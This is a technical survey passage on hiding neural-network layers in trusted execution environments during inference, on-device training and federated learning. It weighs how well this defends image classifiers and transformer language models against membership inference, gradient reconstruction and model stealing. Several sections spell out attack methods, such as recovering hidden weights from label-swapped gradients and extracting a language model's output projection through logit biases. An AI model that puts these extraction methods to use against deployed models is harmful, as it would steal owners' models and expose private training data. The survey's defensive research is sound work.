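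With no weights hidden, the membership attack on CIFAR-100 was 91.0% accurate against AlexNet, 94.2% against VGG-7 and 94.8% against ResNet-20. With *SelTZ*, its accuracy fell to around 50%. But on ResNet-20, hiding a random 10% of the weights worked about as well as the ranked selections. Jeong and Oh suggest that ResNet-20 spreads sensitive information more evenly across its weights.

Another explanation is that the choice of weights hardly mattered. The attack used only activations visible in the normal world, and *SelTZ* keeps the ReLU outputs in the TEE whichever weights it selects. A convolution that directly follows a ReLU usually has to run entirely in the TEE too, because the normal world may not see its input. In VGG-7, three of the seven convolutions run entirely in the TEE, so a setting of 10% hides much more than 10% of the network. The normal world does see activations after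 pooling, which Jeong and Oh consider safe because pooling discards some detail.

*SelTZ* used 50% to 71% less secure memory than DarkneTZ and ran up to 7.3 times as fast. The largest speedup was on VGG-7, which was small enough for DarkneTZ to run entirely inside the TEE. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to fit protected computation into TrustZone than about which weights to protect.

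Jeong and Oh tested neither model stealing nor an attacker who replaces the hidden weights with public ones and runs training records through the resulting surrogate. That attacker would not need the hidden activations. *SelTZ* hides more of the network than Magnitude's 1%, so it might resist this attack better, but its membership results can't show whether it does. A test would have to hide the same ReLU outputs each time and vary only which weights are hidden, with a random selection as the control.

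## Choosing layers to shield during on-device and federated training

A device that trains a model gives an attacker more to work with than a device that only runs one. During inference, the exposed layers reveal their weights and activations. Training adds gradients, and it also changes the weights at every step. An attacker who saves an exposed layer's weights before and after a step of plain gradient descent doesn't even have to watch the calculation, as Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*:

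∂L/∂w = (w_before − w_after) / η

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A gradient can contain the data that produced it. In a fully connected layer, the weight gradient for one example is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and x is the layer's input, which in the first layer is the private record. Each row of the weight gradient is therefore x multiplied by one number, which is also the gradient of that row's bias. If the row is (0.6, 0.2) and the bias gradient is 0.2, dividing the row by the bias gradient gives the input, (3, 1).

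Training programs usually add up the gradients of several examples, which makes the examples harder to separate. An attacker can still search for an image that would produce the observed gradients. *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) reports that such searches work best on early layers and on batches of fewer than eight examples. *FISGuard* (2026) describes a membership inference attack that checks whether a candidate record's activation fits the pattern of a layer's gradient rows.

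### Federated learning and who may attack

In federated learning, a server sends a model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the updated weights the devices send back. This repeats for many rounds. The data stay on the devices, but the updates can leak information about the data.

The server's operator can inspect each device's update separately. A participant sees only the averaged model, but receives a new version every round. Malicious software on a device can read the gradients before the device sends anything. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* describes an attack in which a participant changes its model's weights to increase the loss on a chosen record. If another participant trains on that record, the loss falls abruptly.

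Secure aggregation removes part of the risk by letting the server see only the combined update. But *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that an observer can still attribute properties to individual devices, because different devices take part in each round.

The TEE designs below assume "honest-but-curious" attackers, who follow the training procedure but try to learn what they can. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that these designs do not address poisoning, in which a participant uses its data or updates to corrupt the model.

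### DarkneTZ's backward pass

DarkneTZ can fine-tune a model with its last layers in TrustZone. The forward pass works as it does for inference, except that the ordinary application also passes the correct label to the trusted application. The trusted application computes the loss and updates its own layers. It then returns the gradient with respect to the last exposed activation, and the ordinary application continues the backward pass from there.

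This gives the normal world the exact gradients that the same shield hides during inference. Mo and colleagues included the exposed layers' gradients when they tested fine-tuning and found about as little membership leakage as during inference. But Yang and colleagues used those gradients in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*, and their attack on DarkneTZ still performed well above chance. Their assumption that the attacker has the gradients is more realistic for training than for inference.

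The returned gradient can also reveal the hidden layer. For a final layer with softmax and the usual cross-entropy loss, it is

∂L/∂a = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) wᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, wᵢ holds the hidden weights for that class, and yᵢ is 1 for the supplied label and 0 for the others. An attacker who controls the normal world could submit the same image twice, labelled as a cat and then as a dog. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves w_dog − w_cat, apart from the small change made by the training step in between. Repeating this for every label would give the attacker nearly all of a 100-class classifier in about 100 steps, unless the TEE checked where the labels came from.

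Pooling layers and dropout layers, which set some activations to zero at random during training, make it harder to choose where to split the network. Neither has weights, and in DarkneTZ's software both work directly on the output of the trainable layer before them. To hide a pooling layer and keep the layer after it from being transferred to the normal world in the backward pass, Mo and colleagues also had to move the preceding convolution into the TEE.

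In their timings, processor time during training jumped when the shield reached a pooling layer in AlexNet, and a dropout or pooling layer in VGG-7. A designer therefore saves no processor time during training by shielding a pooling layer but not the convolution before it. During inference, the jumps came one step later, when the convolution entered the TEE. Filling the secure memory raised processor time during training by about 10%, while shielding only the last layer had a negligible effect.

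### PPFL: one layer at a time

PPFL shields every layer while it is learning, though never the whole network at once. Mo and colleagues argue that hiding only the most sensitive layers is not enough in federated learning, where participants see many versions of the model. Their system uses SGX on the server and TrustZone on the devices:

1. The server's enclave creates a layer and sends it, encrypted, to devices with enough secure memory to train it.
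2. Each device's TEE adds a small temporary classifier, so that the layer's output can be scored, and trains both on the device's data.
3. The devices return the encrypted weights, and the server's enclave averages them. The rounds continue until the layer stops improving or reaches a fixed limit.
4. The server releases the finished layer. The devices run it in the normal world without changing it further, while their TEEs train the next layer on its activations.

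Because the released layers are frozen, the TEE doesn't have to send any gradients back to them. However, training each new layer requires repeating the forward passes through all the earlier ones. Training three layers in turn takes six single-layer forward passes for each example, compared with three when they train together.

Mo and colleagues attacked AlexNet and VGG9 models trained on CIFAR-10. A property inference attack tries to tell whether the training data have some characteristic, such as containing photographs of women. AUC measures its success as the chance that the attack scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For reconstruction attacks, a larger error means a worse copy.

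| Attack and measure | Network | Ordinary federated training | PPFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, mean squared error | AlexNet | 0.017 | about 1.3 |
| Reconstruction, mean squared error | VGG9 | 0.008 | about 1.3 |
| Property inference, AUC | AlexNet | 0.930 | about 0.5 |
| Property inference, AUC | VGG9 | 0.862 | about 0.5 |
| Membership inference, precision | AlexNet | 87.4% | 50.6% |
| Membership inference, precision | VGG9 | 76.5% | 50.7% |

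The reconstruction and property inference results follow almost directly from PPFL's design, because these attacks need gradients or intermediate versions of the model and PPFL hides both. The membership inference result also depends on keeping the final layer in the TEE after training.

#### Accuracy and cost

Training layer by layer did not generally make the models less accurate. AlexNet needed 97 rounds to match the 68.5% accuracy that ordinary federated training reached in 150. VGG9 needed 171 rounds and 2.87 times as much network traffic to match ordinary training's 63.1%. VGG9 did poorly when each device had photographs from only two classes. Its accuracy reached about 55% after the second layer, then fell to 38.35% as training continued. Training two layers at a time helped, and on evenly mixed data it cut the rounds VGG9 needed from 1.14 to 0.43 times the number needed by ordinary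 training.

Moving layer-by-layer training into the TEE added little overhead. The largest average increases for any network were 14.6% in processor time, 18.3% in memory and 21.2% in energy. However, layer-by-layer training was much slower than ordinary training. Training every part of AlexNet for one round took 14,316 seconds in total, compared with 3,793 seconds for one ordinary round. For VGG9, the times were 21,924 and 2,890 seconds. Mo and colleagues measured these times with one example per batch, and larger batches were faster.

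Owners can avoid most of this work by starting from a public model. In another test, the devices froze the convolutions of a pre-trained MobileNetV2 or VGG16 and trained only new final layers in the TEE. Accuracy was close to that of training on all the data in one place, and processor time rose by less than 7%, although VGG16 had to be scaled down for the timing test. PPFL was not tested on ResNets, whose skip connections would probably require a whole block to fit in the TEE.

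### GradSec: different layers for different attacks

GradSec, by contrast, hides only the layers that a particular attack needs. Ait Messaoud and colleagues extended DarkneTZ so that it can shield layers that aren't next to each other. The TEE holds each shielded layer's weights, input, output and gradients. The researchers assume that the attacker fully controls the device's normal world and that the server is secure.

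The system has two modes. In static mode, the server fixes the shielded layers for all of training. In dynamic mode, a shielded window of neighbouring layers moves between rounds, and the server sets how often it occupies each position. With a five-layer network and a window of two, the four possible positions are layers 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5.

Shielding the second layer of LeNet-5, a small network with four convolutions and one fully connected layer, was enough to blur the image recovered by the reconstruction attack. The attack couldn't recover a clear image from AlexNet even without a shield. The table gives the AUC for the other attacks.

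| Attack | Network and data | Shielded layers | No shield | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 5 (last) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Membership inference | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 6–8 (fully connected) | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Property inference | LeNet-5, photographs of faces | 2–5, fixed | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Property inference | LeNet-5, photographs of faces | Two at a time, moving | 0.99 | 0.78 |

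These reductions don't give full protection, since an AUC of 0.85 still lets an attacker distinguish many training records from others. Shielding any single layer had no effect on property inference, which suggests that the information is spread through the network. The best moving window spent 60% of its rounds on layers 3 and 4. Wider windows did not help much, with an AUC of 0.77 for three layers and 0.80 for four.

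Skipping layers saved proportionally more memory than time. On a Raspberry Pi, shielding layers 2 and 5 against both reconstruction and membership inference took 1.27 MB of secure memory and 7.4 seconds per round. DarkneTZ cannot skip layers, so it would have to shield layers 2 to 5, which took 1.84 MB and 8.1 seconds. An unprotected round took 2.2 seconds. Most of the extra time was spent allocating secure memory, especially for the last layer's 76,800 weights. Shielding the moving pair, which rarely included that layer, took an average of 3.5 seconds per round.

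#### What the attacker could do instead

Ait Messaoud and colleagues measured speed on real hardware but simulated the shield in the security tests by deleting the hidden layers' gradients from the attacker's data. For property inference, the attack then filled the gaps with average values. A better attacker could exploit the moving window. If a layer is visible in one round, hidden in the next and visible again in the third, the attacker can subtract its weights in the first round from those in the third. This gives the combined update from both rounds, including the hidden one, so the window only partly conceals how the layer changed.

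A more basic problem with the reconstruction result is that shielding only layer 2 leaves layer 1 in the normal world, where it has to receive the training photograph. GradSec encrypts stored photographs, but an attacker who can read the exposed gradients from memory could presumably read the photograph there too. To stop that attacker, the shield would have to begin at the input. Shielding layer 2 would be more useful against someone who sees the gradients but not the device's memory.

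### Pelta: hiding the start of the gradient chain

A participant may also want to fool the model. In evasion attacks, the attacker changes an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it, and then uses it against everyone else who has the same model. One example is a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign. The simplest method uses the gradient with respect to the input, not the weights:

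x_adv = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

An attacker can try to fool an image classifier by changing every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. To defend against this, *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) hides the first layers' weights, activations and gradients in the TEE. By the chain rule, the gradient for the input is the product of each layer's derivatives. Suppose the hidden first step multiplies a pixel by −3, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit of the result. The gradient for the pixel is then −6, so darkening it increases the loss. An attacker who knows only the 2 can't tell whether to make the pixel lighter or darker.

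Shielding a middle layer would not work, because the device has to pass correct gradients back through it to train the earlier layers. An attacker could read those gradients as they leave the shielded layer on its input side, then continue backpropagating through the earlier layers.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) tested the defence against six attacks. They started with 1,000 images that each network classified correctly. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly after two of the attacks: PGD, which takes many small steps, and APGD, which also adjusts the step size.

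| Network | PGD, no shield | PGD, shielded | APGD, no shield | APGD, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (vision transformer) | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 (large ResNet) | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

The shield covers 1.34% of ViT-L/16 and needs an estimated 15.16 MB, including gradients, while the shield for the BiT network needs only 65 KB. The team simulated the shield and did not measure its effect on training speed.

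The attacker in these tests was weak because it filled in for the hidden steps by using random numbers to stretch the last visible gradient back to the size of the image. Shielding protected convolutional networks less well than transformers because their early gradients still show roughly where in the image a change would matter. A attacker with a public model could use its first layers in place of the random numbers, and first layers are the ones that public models replace best. Queyrut and colleagues leave this attack to future work, along with one that trains a substitute for the hidden layers, and suggest that owners train their own first layers. They also say that Pelta doesn't defend against attacks that only query the model.

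### Which layers each attack favours

The tests point to different parts of the network for each kind of attack.

| Attacker's aim | Layers to shield | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a training image | Early convolutions | Their gradients retain visual detail |
| Identify a training record | Last layers | They respond most differently to training records |
| Infer a property of the data | A changing set, or all layers | The signal is spread out |
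| Craft a misleading image | First layers | The gradient has to pass through them to reach the input |

A shield chosen for one purpose can therefore do little for another. DarkneTZ shields the final layer, which does not stop evasion attacks during training because the gradients come back out of the TEE. Pelta shields the first layers, so the later layers' gradients, which membership inference uses, remain exposed. The evidence for shielding particular layers is limited, since GradSec's choices are based on two small networks.

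The best choice may differ between devices. *SelectiveShield* (2025) reports that participants with different kinds of data identify different parameters as sensitive, so a single list from the server may suit some of them poorly. FISGuard, which does not use a TEE, chooses layers by what an attacker can observe. It protects a linear layer if the device trains it, the layer directly receives activations from private records, and the server can see its update. This rule excludes frozen layers, such as those in PPFL.

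### Training small adapters

Many owners now fine-tune large models by training an adapter and leaving the original weights alone. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a correction to a weight matrix W:

ΔW = (α/r) · BA

where α is a scaling factor and A and B are thin matrices whose shared dimension, r, is small. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. An adapter looks ideal for a TEE because it is small and contains everything the owner trained.

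*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) keeps a trained adapter private on a cloud server by using TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. It covers only inference and excludes attacks that copy the adapter by querying it. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train adapters on a phone without a TEE. The NPU multiplies by the frozen weights, and the CPU handles the adapters and their updates. Moving the CPU's work into TrustZone seems a natural next step.

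That would not be enough if the TEE exchanged plain numbers with the frozen layers outside. For each token, the TEE would receive an activation x and return ΔW·x in the forward pass, then receive a gradient δ and return ΔWᵀ·δ in the backward pass. The forward outputs are all combinations of the same r directions, and the backward outputs are all combinations of another set of r directions. From eight varied examples of each, an attacker could in principle work out both sets and how they connect, and so recover the whole correction. With inference alone, the attacker might need as many as 4,096 activations. Random masks could hide the exchange, but they would have to cover both passes.

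*VeilTune* (2026) considers a related case in which one party owns the training data and another owns the adapter. It notes that the data owner can add public sentences to the training batches as extra queries without breaking the protocol's rules.

### What the finished model still exposes

Hiding the training process does not remove what the model has learned. PPFL's designers keep only the last layer in the TEE because they say it is the only one with sensitive membership information. In the measurements in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, however, the second-to-last layer leaked almost as much. A participant could also train a replacement for the shielded layer. Each device in PPFL's CIFAR-10 experiments had 500 labelled photographs, about as many labels as the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark could get through queries. That attacker rebuilt DarkneTZ's final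 layer and still did much better than random guessing at inferring membership.

An owner can't judge this risk from accuracy alone. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* compared two finished CIFAR-100 models with similar gaps between training and test accuracy, and the larger DenseNet leaked much more than the ResNet. Fine-tuning on a device adds another risk, because an attacker with copies of the model from before and after can look for the effect of the new data alone. Adapters store that effect in a separate file of a few megabytes. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), an overview of language models on small devices, argues that this separation makes training text easier to extract than it would be from a fully fine-tuned model.

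Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal about any one record. The device caps the size of each update and adds random noise to it. In older experiments cited by Mo and colleagues, strong noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by around 20 percentage points. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), which applies the method to adapters trained by many devices, reports performance comparable to existing federated fine-tuning. The noise protects the training data from anyone who receives the update or the final model, while a TEE can hide the original gradient from software on the device until the noise is added.

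## Choosing layers to shield in transformer language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, and TensorShield was also tested only on convolutional networks, which are built differently from transformer language models. In the main experiment on where to place a shield in a transformer language model, hiding the first blocks worked far better than hiding the last, whereas in the image benchmark hiding the first layers worked slightly worse. The attackers in the two experiments also started from different weights, which may matter more than the type of network.

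### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard design for these models is the transformer. Its token embedding is a table that maps each token to a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then updates the list for every token. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The output projection then multiplies the last token's list by a matrix to give one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the logits into probabilities, picks the next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

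The blocks in a transformer are nearly uniform in size. In Llama2-7B, each of the 32 blocks has about 202 million weights, and the token embedding and output projection have 131 million each. At two bytes per weight, one block needs 405 MB, nearly 28 times the secure memory available to DarkneTZ on the HiKey board. Every block also does about the same amount of arithmetic, so the position of the shielded blocks makes little difference to memory or running time, unlike in ResNet18.

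Each block also has a residual connection, which carries information past the block like the skip connections in ResNets. AlexNet and VGG have no such connections.

An image classifier returns one label per query, whereas a 200-token answer from a language model gives an attacker 200 labels. But a language model generates each token based on the earlier ones, so one wrong token can spoil the rest of an answer.

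### Hiding a block and retraining it

In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a company that installs its model on a customer's servers. The customer wants to keep its data in-house and fine-tune the model, while the company wants to prevent copying. Their system, SOLID, hides the first one or two blocks in secure hardware and leaves the rest open to fine-tuning. With the first block of Llama2-7B hidden, fine-tuning raised the score on a school maths test from 20% to 29%, almost the same as with nothing hidden.

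The attacker knows the architecture, copies the exposed weights, fills the hidden blocks with random weights and trains the resulting copy on 51,000 examples of the victim's answers. Half of the prompts are general instructions, and half are practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the main version of the attack, the attacker trains all the weights. The table shows the copy's average score on sixteen benchmarks as a percentage of the victim's.

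| Model | Blocks hidden | At the start | Just past the middle | At or near the end | Whole model hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 | 25% | not tested | 80% | 26% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 31% | 37% | 86% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 26% | 29% | 64% | 26% |
| Phi-2 | 2 of 32 | 29% | 73% | 88% | 26% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2 of 24 | 35% | 77% | 90% | 34% |
| OPT-350M | 2 of 24 | 89% | 85% | 85% | 61% |

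When the first blocks of the five larger models were hidden, the copies learned almost nothing. Many of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so a copy can score well above zero by guessing. The copy of Llama2-7B scored 49.6% on a test with two options per question, where guessing would average 50%, and zero on programming and school maths. With the next-to-last block hidden instead, it scored 50.6% on MMLU, higher than the victim's 45.8%, probably because of the practice questions.

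More attack data hardly helped against SOLID. When Huang and colleagues increased it to 500,000 examples, the copy of Llama2-7B improved only from 25.3% to 25.8% of the victim's performance. (These figures average the ratios for the separate benchmarks, so they differ slightly from the table.) With the last block hidden instead, the copy improved from 86.5% to 96.9%.

How far the safe region extends varies widely between models. In Llama2-7B, hiding any one of the tested blocks before about the 14th worked as well as hiding the whole model. In Mistral-7B, this held until around the 24th block. In both Phi models, moving the shield from the first two blocks to the next two let the copy reach 56%. In OPT-350M, no position worked nearly as well as hiding the whole model, and blocks near the middle worked best, at 81%.

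In Llama2-7B, hiding only the first block's attention weights was less effective than hiding the whole block. The copy reached 56% in the first case and about 30% in the second.

SOLID is meant to prevent theft and gives little protection to training records. A membership attack that used only the model's answers had an AUC of 0.72 against it.

### How an early error could spread

Huang and colleagues explain the advantage of early blocks with a simplified transformer that has attention but no feed-forward layers. Each block adds to every token a weighted average of all the tokens:

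X ← X + AX

Here X has one row per token, and each row of A holds the weights for one average and adds up to 1.

Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1, and attention weights them equally. Their average is 2, so the block adds 2 to each, giving 5 and 3. The difference between them is still 2, but their average has doubled to 4. After ten such blocks, the values are 2,049 and 2,047. The part the tokens share doubles at every block, while their differences grow more slowly, so the tokens eventually become hard to distinguish.

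The team's theorem covers a network with infinitely many blocks, one of which the attacker has replaced. If the replaced block comes before a certain fraction of the network's depth, the tokens almost certainly become indistinguishable. If it comes later, the tokens stay distinguishable in some models. The idea is that a wrong block introduces an error shared by all the tokens, and later blocks amplify it, so the error grows less when the wrong block is late and has fewer blocks after it.

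This is a weak explanation for the experiments, because the doubling also happens in the intact model. In the simplified network, the victim's own tokens would merge too unless their common part was exactly zero. Real models also differ from the simplified network because they have feed-forward layers and a finite number of blocks. A simpler explanation is that a random first block gives every exposed block activations it was not trained on, the same mismatch already seen in image classifiers.

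### An attacker with a public model

The results for language models and image classifiers seem to disagree, possibly because the attackers used different weights. The attacker in the SOLID tests used random weights, while the one in the image benchmark used public layers. In transfer experiments by Yosinski's team, first layers copied from another task worked far better than random ones.

Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who replaces the hidden layers with layers from a related public model. This would have been easy for some of the models they attacked. For example, Meta released both Llama2-7B-chat and its base model. Hiding the first block of a fine-tuned public model may therefore protect it much less than the table suggests. The results are more relevant to models that their owners trained from scratch.

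The comparison with full hiding has a similar weakness. Hiding the whole model looks almost perfect because the attacker starts with 7 billion random weights and can't learn a language from 51,000 answers. A real thief would probably start with a public language model. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, studied attackers who see only a model's outputs, and found that training on text generated by a Qwen3 model specialised in maths recovered 96% of its private capability. SOLID might match full hiding against such an attacker, but neither would prevent the theft.

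In another version of the attack, the attacker records the hidden block's outputs and trains the replacement to reproduce them. This did no better against SOLID, and the copy of Llama2-7B again reached 25%. That is surprising even for a model trained from scratch, because the attacker should in principle have had plenty of data. If the examples average 100 tokens, 51,000 of them provide 5.1 million token positions with 4,096 numbers each, or about 100 numbers for every weight in the block. The attack may therefore have failed because of its training settings.

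The case for hiding early blocks depends on experiments by this one group. A useful independent test would use the same models but fill the hidden blocks with public weights, and train the replacement on recorded activations with several settings.

### Does tolerance to damage predict recovery?

Training a copy for every possible choice of layers to shield would take too much computation, so SOLID uses a shortcut called distillation difficulty. It puts random weights in the candidate blocks and measures how badly the model performs without retraining. In Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and the two Phi models, the attacker recovered less when the model performed worse on this test, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98. In OPT-350M the correlation was no stronger than −0.33.

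The strong correlations are less useful than they look, because the attacker also started with random weights in the hidden blocks, and the score measures how bad that starting point is. An attacker with public weights would have a different starting point, which the score doesn't measure.

Removing a block from a model usually does less damage than randomising it, because the residual connection passes the block's input on unchanged. If the model works almost as well without the block, an attacker trying to steal the model doesn't need to recover it, which is a good reason not to shield it against theft. A model's heavy dependence on a block is only a weak reason to shield it, because the attacker may be able to download the block or quickly relearn it.

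Work on smaller stand-ins for large models also suggests that late layers are easier to do without. *Zero Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025) describes stand-ins that keep a language model's early layers and replace the late ones. Image encoders trained with a stand-in worked with the full model too. However, the aim was to connect images to a language model, which requires much less than reproducing everything the model can do.

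A possible reason, suggested in *Direct Multi-Token Decoding* (2025), is that early layers may encode the input, middle layers do the reasoning and late layers turn the result into tokens, although there are no clear boundaries between them. An attacker who keeps the early and middle layers would then have most of what makes the model valuable.

### Recovering the output projection

Hiding only the last layer is especially risky if the model returns detailed scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the output projections of commercial models through their public interfaces, without access to any of the weights. The logits for a prompt are

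z = Wg

where g is the list of h numbers that enters the projection, and W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the smallest LLaMA model, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every set of 32,000 logits therefore depends on only 4,096 numbers, which makes the following attack possible:

1. The attacker collects the logits for more than h different prompts and arranges them in a matrix.
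2. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds how many independent directions the matrix contains. This number is h.
3. The same calculation gives WG, which is the projection multiplied by an unknown h×h matrix G.

OpenAI's interface did not return all the logits, only the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. But users could add a bias to chosen tokens. If the attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, they join the normally likeliest token, R, in the top five. For each of the four,

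zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where y is the reported log-probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 25,000 queries give all the relative logits for one prompt.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the projections of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for $4 and $12, apart from the unknown matrix G. They estimated that doing the same for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract those weights. They saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond this layer.

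OpenAI and Google have since made the attack harder or more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that the method no longer works once a provider removes the bias option. Hiding only the probabilities does not stop the attack, because Carlini and colleagues could still work out the relative logits by changing the biases and observing which token the model output. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) uses rounding effects to recover the original logits, including a shared constant that the probabilities do not reveal.

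The task is easier for someone who holds a model with only the projection inside the TEE, because they can read g in the normal world and there is no unknown G. If the TEE returns all the log-probabilities, they can solve for the projection as they could for an image classifier's final layer. About 4,096 varied token positions, or a few pages of text, should be enough for Llama2-7B. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes a similar earlier attack, in which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted a private last layer that an owner had added to the public language model BERT.

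Returning only text prevents this calculation but not retraining. In the SOLID tests, the attacker recovered most of the model's performance even when the whole last block was hidden. Nie and colleagues found that the top few logits were much less useful to an attacker than generated text, and that training on those logits recovered only 12% of the private capability.

### What recent designs put in the TEE

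To protect a user's text, designers shield the ends of the network, where the text enters and leaves. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) puts only the token embedding in an SGX enclave on the user's side and runs the remaining layers on a remote GPU server. Each token has a fixed entry in the embedding table, so a server with a copy of the table could identify tokens from their embeddings. The system also replaces sensitive tokens with similar ones, which limits what the server could learn this way. *NOIR* (2026) protects both prompts and generated code by running the first few and last few blocks on the user's side, without a TEE, and the middle blocks in the cloud.

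To protect the owner's weights, recent designs usually shield certain types of operation rather than whole blocks. Zhou and colleagues describe how this works. The large matrix multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers contain the private weights. Comparing tokens with one another uses no stored weights, but the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. Normalisation, activation functions and residual additions take little computation. Recent systems keep these light operations in the TEE and send the rest to the GPU after disguising the weights.

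*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* attributes this change to the fact that shielding selected layers protects only part of the model and underuses the GPU. With the change, security depends on the disguise, and the paper describes an attack that recovered the secrets protecting one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

Li and colleagues shield adapters instead. In the language-model version of TEESlice, the owner leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU, trains only LoRA adapters on private data and keeps them in the TEE. Because the owner separates the private weights before training, they do not have to work out afterwards which blocks contain private information. Li and colleagues report that this protects the model as well as shielding all of it. As with adapters trained on a device, the exchange with the GPU still has to be masked. The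 method also requires a suitable public model, so it does not help a company that trained all of its model's weights itself.

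## How much each strategy must shield to match full protection

The strategies hide very different amounts of a network at their recommended settings, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore also increased how much each strategy shielded until the attacker did no better than against a fully shielded model. They then compared how much of the network's computation each strategy had placed inside the TEE.

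### The smallest sufficient shield

Let C be one way of setting a shield, such as "the last three layers". Let cost(C) be the share of the network's operations that then run in the TEE, and attack(C) the attacker's accuracy. The owner wants

C* = arg min cost(C), subject to |attack(C) − attack(full)| < Δ

where attack(full) is the accuracy against a fully shielded model and Δ is the tolerance. If a thief's surrogate of the fully shielded model scores 15% and Δ is one percentage point, the owner looks for the cheapest shield that keeps the surrogate between 14% and 16%.

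Zhang and colleagues tried shields of increasing size and repeated both attacks on each. To shield the last layers, they started at the output and moved towards the input, one convolution at a time in AlexNet and VGG16 and one residual block at a time in ResNet18. To shield the first layers, they started at the input and moved towards the output in the same steps. For the largest weights, they tried 1%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the network, and for random intermediate layers, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table gives the average share of computation that each strategy needed to shield over the twelve main cases.

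| Strategy | To match full protection against stealing | To match full protection against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82.13% | 16.51% |
| First layers | 94.88% | 68.46% |
| Largest weights | 90.60% | 56.05% |
| Intermediate layers | 95.42% | 42.28% |

The averages for stealing make partial shields look better than they were. In 35 of the 48 combinations of strategy and case, the figure was 100% because no partial shield on the list was enough. This happened in eight of the twelve cases for the last layers, eleven for the first layers, six for the largest weights and ten for intermediate layers.

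Even the best average, with 82.13% of the computation inside the TEE, saves little time over shielding the whole network. If the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, the network takes about 25 times as long as on the GPU alone (0.18 + 0.82 × 30 ≈ 25). Against membership inference, shielding the last layers puts 16.51% of the computation inside the TEE, and the network takes about six times as long.

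Across twenty cases, Li and colleagues report nearly equal averages against stealing, 82.73% for the last layers and 82.18% for the largest weights. The average for the largest weights includes two cases in which the surrogate probably failed to train, ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 (20.35%) and on UTKFace (5.22%). Without those two cases, the averages are 85.4% for the last layers and 89.9% for the largest weights.

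Those two cases point to a weakness in the search, which accepts the smallest shield that passes and so can stop too early if a single attack fails. The coarse steps can also overstate the shield needed. A result of 100% for the largest weights means that hiding 90% of them was not enough, but 95% might have been.

### Why the last layers do best against membership inference

Shielding only the final classifier usually left the membership attack well above chance, but shielding somewhat more of the network at the same end stopped it. All four AlexNet cases required shielding 15.78% of the computation, which corresponds to the last convolution and the classifier under the benchmark's formula for counting operations. All four ResNet18 cases required 23.97%, covering the last two residual blocks and the classifier. VGG16 required between one and four convolutions, or 3.01% to 21.07%.

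One reason is that the attack uses the surrogate's confidence scores, which the late layers produce. If the attacker builds those layers from a public model and a few hundred labels, they have never been fitted to the victim's training records, so they are unlikely to produce unusual confidence on those records. Late convolutions can also require little computation. On a 32×32 image, the last convolutions in VGG16 compute each filter at only four positions.

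For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, hiding the first 62.54% of the computation also reduced the attack to guessing, although it left the last three blocks exposed. This suggests that the late weights alone are not enough to identify training records. The attack apparently works only if the surrogate has the victim's late layers together with the earlier layers they were trained with.

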